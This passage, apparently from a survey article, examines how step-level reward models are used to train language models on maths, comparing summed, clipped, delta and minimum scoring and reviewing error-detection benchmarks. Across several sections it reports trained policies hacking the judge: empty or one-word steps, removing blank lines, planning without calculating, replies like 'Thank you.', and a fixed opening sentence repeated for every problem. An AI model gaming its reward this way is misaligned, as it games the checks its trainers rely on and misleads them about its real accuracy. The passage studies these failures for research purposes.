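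After one pass through the data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas training with only the bonus for correct answers raised it to 30.6%. The policy whose accuracy fell had learned to write many empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." (score 0.98) and "Solve." (0.93), and its total score was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the response had more than 140 steps. Later in training, some steps were a single word or an emoji.

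The bonus for a correct answer was too small to prevent this. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its variant for process reward models, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

Gao, Xu and colleagues then tried two ways to limit the sum:

- Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the four steps in the example earn 0, −0.3, 0 and 0, so extra good steps add nothing.
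- Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. It gives the last step no process reward, because the bonus already covers the final answer. The example becomes 0.7, −0.7, 0.9 and 0.

Under Delta, the rewards from any step except the last, added up through the end of the response, equal that step's own score. The second step's total is therefore still only 0.2, however many steps follow. With both changes, the collapse no longer occurred and accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point above that of a policy rewarded only for correct answers.

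### Giving credit by the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, which training uses to calculate the step's advantage. Every later step gets a return of zero. In the running example, the returns are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

The team implemented this by changing the step scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. If r_i is the score of step i, the new score is

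r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T),

where the sum covers all the steps in the response. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the low score in the example stays at almost exactly 0.2 and the other three fall below 0.001.

The method clearly shows the first weakness of a minimum rule, because an error after the worst step has almost no effect on the process reward. If the worst step in a long response comes early, the judge's scores would give very little guidance about the rest.

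#### Results of the training

The team trained their own judge on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 maths problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct final answers | 48.3 | 45.3 |
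| Step scores, minimum | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

(The paper gives 49.3 for the third row, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

Training on summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and the average had dropped to around 30 by training step 80. The minimum rule avoided this early collapse. It also matched training on correct answers without using them, and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

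The averages make the mixed reward's advantage look more certain than it is. Most of the advantage comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The paper also reports the best saved checkpoint from each run, which favours methods whose scores peak and then decline.

#### How policies still exploited the judge

When training used only step scores, the minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied only on the judge.

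Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies exploited the step scores.

When the step scores were added up, the policy learned to plan a solution and never carry it out, because the judge scored planning steps well and wrong calculations badly. One response explained in seven steps how to simplify a trigonometric expression without calculating anything. The policy left out the calculations, where it was likely to make errors, rather than making errors the judge would miss.

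In another version, the advantage calculation penalised responses with more steps. The software split responses into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped using blank lines. The judge then received the whole solution as a single step.

The most common outcome with step scores alone was an irrelevant or empty reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't tell that no solution will follow. A reply like this contains no mathematical error, and when the lowest step score sets the score for the whole response, there is no later step to lower it.

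The team saw a different failure, involving long responses, when it doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with the mixed reward. Highly repetitive responses with correct final answers appeared at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the step judge did not catch the repetition. Giving no reward to repetitive responses hardly helped, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition check missed.

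*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes policies trained for mathematical reasoning that write either many correct but unnecessary steps or very few steps. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw rewards rise while accuracy fell under existing step judges. They report that their own judge was more resistant to this problem, and that training with it worked about as well as training on correct answers.

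### Two step judges on very hard problems

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used step judges, each as the only source of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its last score. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest score.

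#### Under the last score

With the Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

The team then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. Rephrasing therefore removed 43% of the gain from training. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork judge's score by only 0.02 on average, so the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of rephrasing in general.

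Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part of the gain that survived rephrasing to content. But almost all the answers were still wrong, so the reasoning may not have improved. The policy may instead have learned to choose steps that the judge overrates however they are worded.

Scoring each solution by its last step alone could have let this policy make early mistakes without being penalised. However, the study doesn't record where the mistakes were, and a judge that overrates a certain style throughout a solution would produce the same results.

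#### Under the minimum

With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This is an example of the last row of the earlier table. The sentence has no errors, and any attempt at a solution could only lower the minimum score. This is clear evidence that a policy can exploit a step judge, but we can learn little from it about errors in long responses, because the policy stopped writing long responses.

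#### How far the results apply

Both runs used a small policy and problems it could almost never solve. Training had very few correct solutions to reinforce, so even a much better judge might not have raised accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on step scores alone, and its average score rose from 33.5% to 40.3%. That policy specialised in mathematics and worked on easier problems. Problem difficulty may therefore explain more of the failure than policy size, although the two studies also used different judges and training methods.

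### Can step judges find the errors?

A rule for combining scores can only work if the judge scores wrong steps lower than right ones. On ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 70.8 on grade-school problems but only 21.0 on the hardest ones, and averaged 42.1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the judge Tiwari and colleagues were using when their policy collapsed, averaged 73.5, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3. Their policy therefore exploited a judge that was among the best of its type at finding errors.

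ProcessBench solutions are fairly short, averaging about five to nine steps, and many of their first errors come early. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts marked all 1,860 steps and counted any step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. Errors tended to begin in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps.

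The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. GPT-5, which wrote out its verdicts and was judging some of its own solutions, scored 69.7. Weaker judges mostly failed by marking nearly every step as correct. With such a judge, even the lowest step score in a wrong solution would be high.

Finding the first error in a solution is harder than judging individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on the actions of tool-using agents, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models but up to about 25% less consistent. With better ways of eliciting its judgements, Qwen3.5-35B performed about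 as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The most direct evidence on long reasoning comes from DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens each. People marked the errors in each section of a solution, and judges had to find all the faulty sections.

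The best model, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8% (calculated here from precision and recall). The best step judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2%, and the Skywork judge from Tiwari and colleagues' experiment scored 3.1%. Prompted language models got worse as solutions grew longer, while step judges stayed at about the same low level. Huang and colleagues saw a similar contrast on prose between a prompted judge and a classifier.

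Skywork's 3.1% partly reflects the cut-off that the benchmark used to turn scores into verdicts. How often the lowest-scoring section contains an error is more relevant to a minimum rule and can be measured without a cut-off. The lowest-scoring section contained an error 31.9% of the time for the Skywork judge and 49.2% of the time for the Qwen judge. If developers had used the Qwen judge's minimum to train a policy on these solutions, about half the scores would have come from sections without an error.
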